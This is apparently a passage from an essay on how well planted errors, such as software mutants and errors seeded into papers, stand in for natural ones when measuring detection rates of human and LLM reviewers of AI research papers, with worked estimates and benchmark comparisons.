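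*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked this assumption with 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each real fault, the study compared a set of tests with and without the one that exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute, the extra test should also catch additional mutants. It did for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and the remaining 17% had no link to mutants. Tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults.

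The team selected the real faults from 1,179 apparent fixes, keeping only faults that it could isolate and reproduce with one of the developers' own tests. Because the set was drawn from fixes, it could not include faults that nobody had noticed.

Mutants can therefore help tell good tests from bad ones but still give the wrong detection rate. In *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018) used the same 357 faults to compare eight methods of deciding which tests to run first. On average, the methods looked about 20% better on mutants than on real faults. After the team removed trivial and redundant mutants, the methods looked about 3% worse on mutants than on real faults. The method that did best on mutants was not always the best on real faults, and how well the two rankings agreed varied by program.

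Planted errors can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Andrews (2005) concluded that this seems true of faults planted by hand, but that automatically generated mutants resemble real faults. A person who plants an error to test somebody usually tries to make it difficult, whereas a tool that changes symbols at random doesn't select for difficulty.

### Counting mistakes in published AI papers

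*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides the numbers for a rough version of Mills's calculation on research papers. Its checker uses GPT-5 to list a paper's mistakes, then uses GPT-5 again to remove those that look like false alarms. Across 2,500 papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR, the checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

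Some errors were trivial, such as one paper giving the number of training steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others were serious, such as an invalid proof step that undermined three of a paper's four main theoretical results.

To measure precision, the researchers read all 316 reports on 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning the mistake might change a result or mislead a typical reader. To measure the detection rate, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

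The checker reported 4.66 × 0.832, or about 3.9, real mistakes per paper. If it finds 60% of natural mistakes, as it did of planted ones, then:

natural mistakes per paper = 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This figure is only an illustration, because several of its assumptions are doubtful. The team drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had reported at least one substantive mistake, so they weren't typical, and the checker's precision may be different on other papers. The sample of planted errors is also so small that the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, which would give between 5.5 and 7.8 mistakes per paper.

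The largest doubt is whether natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. They may be harder to find on average, because a published paper's authors and peer reviewers have already missed them. If the checker finds only 40% of natural mistakes, the estimate rises to 9.7 per paper. If they are easier to find than planted ones and the checker finds 80%, the estimate falls to 4.8.

The checker's reports also distort which mistakes appear common, because it finds some kinds more easily than others. To correct for this, Litvak suggests dividing the number of errors found in each category by that category's detection rate. If a system catches only a tenth of some kind of error, there should be ten times as many as it found. The last column of the table applies this correction to Bianchi and colleagues' figures, assuming that the checker's precision is the same in every category.

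| Where the mistake is | Share of reported mistakes | Detection rate for planted errors | Estimated share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 54.0% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Text | 31.4% | 55.9% | 35% |
| Tables and figures | 9.3% | 61.9% | 9% |
| Cross-references | 5.3% | 53.8% | 6% |

Because the detection rates are so similar, the correction lowers the total only slightly, from 6.5 to 6.3 mistakes per paper. Litvak acknowledges that his method fails for errors that no system can catch, because the estimate would require dividing zero by zero.

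Experimental design has the same problem. Bianchi and colleagues wanted to count only mistakes with a clear right answer, so they told the checker not to comment on design choices. A paper with an untuned baseline or a badly chosen test set could therefore be reported as having no errors. The estimate of 6.5 leaves out most of the flaws that reproducibility studies document, so the table doesn't show that half of all flaws in AI papers are mathematical.

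### Errors that authors have admitted

Another approach is to collect natural errors instead of planting them. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* to build SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields. They started with comments on withdrawn papers and complaints on PubPeer, about 27,000 of which pointed to a specific place in a paper. They kept only errors in recent papers that a reader could detect without outside material, such as code or another paper, which left 273. They accepted an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it, and checked the remaining cases by hand.

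The best model in the original test, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and the other eight models found 6% or less. These models date from early 2025 and are now well behind the leading ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

On the same test, o3 had a measured precision of 6.1%, which is almost certainly an underestimate. That figure implies roughly 300 reports across the 83 papers, of which about 19 matched a listed error and the rest were counted as false. Son and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that models had found genuine errors missing from the list, although their own experts came across one such error. Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest four confirmed mistakes per AI paper. If papers in other fields contain a similar number, many of the reports counted as false could be correct.

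Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8% of the planted errors in FLAWS, which uses ICML papers, about twice the rate an earlier version of the model achieved on the natural errors in SPOT. Images explain part of the gap, since Gemini found none of SPOT's duplicated figures. But it found just 6.9% of errors when given only the text of SPOT papers whose errors didn't involve figures. These results suggest that natural errors are harder to find, but don't establish it, because SPOT covers many more fields than FLAWS and requires the model to describe the error correctly, while FLAWS only requires it to identify the right passage.

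SPOT's errors aren't a random sample of natural ones either, because someone noticed each of them and the paper's authors agreed it was an error. Only two of the 91 concern the experimental setup, perhaps because it is easier to convince an author that an image is duplicated or a proof is broken than that a baseline is weak. Leakage has affected hundreds of papers but often can't be detected from the text, so SPOT's rules would have excluded many such cases.

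The survey of research benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues describes a closer comparison, in which the checker and the task stayed the same. CiteAudit (2026) tests whether a checker can tell that a reference doesn't exist or has the wrong details, using one collection of generated references and another of real ones. The detection rate fell only slightly, from 97.1% on the generated collection to 95.1% on the real one, but precision fell from 94.7% to 74.9%. Of every 100 references the checker reported as faulty, about five were fine in the generated collection and about 25 in the real one. Part of this drop may come from the mix of references, because precision falls when faulty ones are rarer, even if the checker recognises them equally well.

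### The planter chooses the mix

A set of planted errors can also be unrepresentative even when each error is realistic, because the planter decides how many of each kind to include. Zubeldia and colleagues planted equal numbers of four kinds of error. Litvak also spread his errors evenly across categories, and says his most important limitation is that the mix of errors in real papers is unknown.

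An overall detection rate is an average of the rates for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall detection rate = w₁·d₁ + w₂·d₂ + …

Here *d* is the detection rate for one kind of error and *w* is that kind's share of all errors. Suppose a test contains 80 arithmetic errors and 20 cases of leakage, but the ratio of the two among natural errors is 30 to 70. Reviewer A is good at arithmetic, and reviewer B understands experiments better.

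| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for arithmetic errors | 90% | 60% |
| Detection rate for leakage | 20% | 70% |
| Overall, with the test's mix (80 to 20) | 76% | 62% |
| Overall, with the natural mix (30 to 70) | 41% | 67% |

Reviewer A scores 14 points higher than B on the test, but B would find far more of the natural errors. A finds more errors than B only if arithmetic errors make up more than 62.5% of the total.

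Something similar could have happened with SPOT. Son and colleagues collected so many duplicated figures that they removed many of them to keep one kind of error from dominating the benchmark. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found less than 5% of the equation and proof errors but 44.4% of the duplicated figures. On these two kinds alone, o3 leads comfortably, because SPOT's final version has 37 equation and proof errors and 27 duplicated figures. If duplicated figures had made up 60% of these errors, o3 would have found 25% of the total and GPT-4.1 at least 27%.

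Nobody has reliable figures for how common each kind of flaw is in machine-learning papers. The leakage survey gives a count of affected papers but no rate, and Bianchi and colleagues' shares cover only the kinds of mistake that their checker looked for. To get better figures, experts would have to examine a random sample of papers for every kind of flaw, using the code and logs where the paper isn't enough. Until then, a detection rate for each kind of error is more useful than one overall rate, since readers can weight the rates by how common they think each kind is. These rates still don't help if the planted errors of a given kind are unusually easy or hard to detect.

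### Filters that favour some reviewers

Test builders often discard errors that a particular model can find, as Xi and colleagues did for FLAWS. This makes the remaining errors harder than natural ones of the same kind and can distort comparisons between reviewers.

Suppose reviewers A and B each find 60 of 100 planted errors, and 40 of the errors are found by both. If the builder removes every error that A found, 40 remain. B finds 20 of these, a detection rate of 50%, and A finds none, although the two reviewers are equally good. In practice A will find some of them on another attempt, as GPT-5 did in FLAWS, but it is still at a disadvantage. So are models that tend to miss the same errors as A.

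Some filtering can make a test more realistic. For example, removing trivial and redundant mutants brought results closer to those on real faults. It is safer to remove errors that practically every reviewer catches than those that one particular model catches. The builder can also report scores with and without the filter. Ebadian and colleagues also filtered out easy pairs, and they warn against reading their accuracy figures as estimates of how much harm such models would do in real use, because nobody knows how often these flaws occur.

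### Signs of an edit

Filters usually make planted errors harder to detect than natural ones, but clumsy editing makes them easier. A sentence rewritten by a language model may differ in style from the surrounding text, and a reviewer may become suspicious of it without understanding the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues checked for unnatural prose, but they note that a model trained on their benchmark could still learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of judging the method. Their source papers also tend to be clearly written, so an edit may stand out more than it would in an ordinary paper.

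The language model that plants the errors can also rewrite some sound passages without changing their meaning, so that a change of style no longer signals an error. If a reviewer objects to these passages as often as to the flawed ones, it is reacting to the wording.

The contradictions that planted errors create are harder to remove. Researchers who misunderstand a procedure will probably describe it the same way throughout the paper, but someone who plants an error by changing one sentence leaves the rest as written by people who understood the procedure. Natural errors can also cause contradictions, as in the paper that gives both 500 and 1,000 training steps, but these errors are mostly slips rather than misunderstandings.

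Planted flaws also tend to come one at a time, while a real experiment may have several weaknesses that interact. Experts may also be unable to judge some design choices without running both versions, so Ebadian and colleagues regard their models' scores as optimistic.

### Putting natural errors back

A planted error can be a natural one that was fixed and then put back. Just and colleagues made each faulty program by taking the corrected version and undoing only the repair, so the fault was natural and the team knew exactly where it was. Someone testing reviewers of machine-learning research could do the same wherever a reproducibility study has published corrected code. The DeepSpeed bug that weakened the fine-tuning baselines would be a good candidate, because Limozin and colleagues have measured how much fixing it changes the scores.

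Natural errors that have already been found and corrected can be used in place of planted ones. Unlike a human tester, an AI reviewer starts each session with no memory of having found an error before. But it may have read about the correction during training, in which case it could recognise the error without understanding it. Son and colleagues used only papers from 2024 onwards to reduce this risk, and a test for current models would need more recent corrections. Such a test would still contain only errors that somebody had found, so it couldn't show how well reviewers detect errors that everybody has missed.
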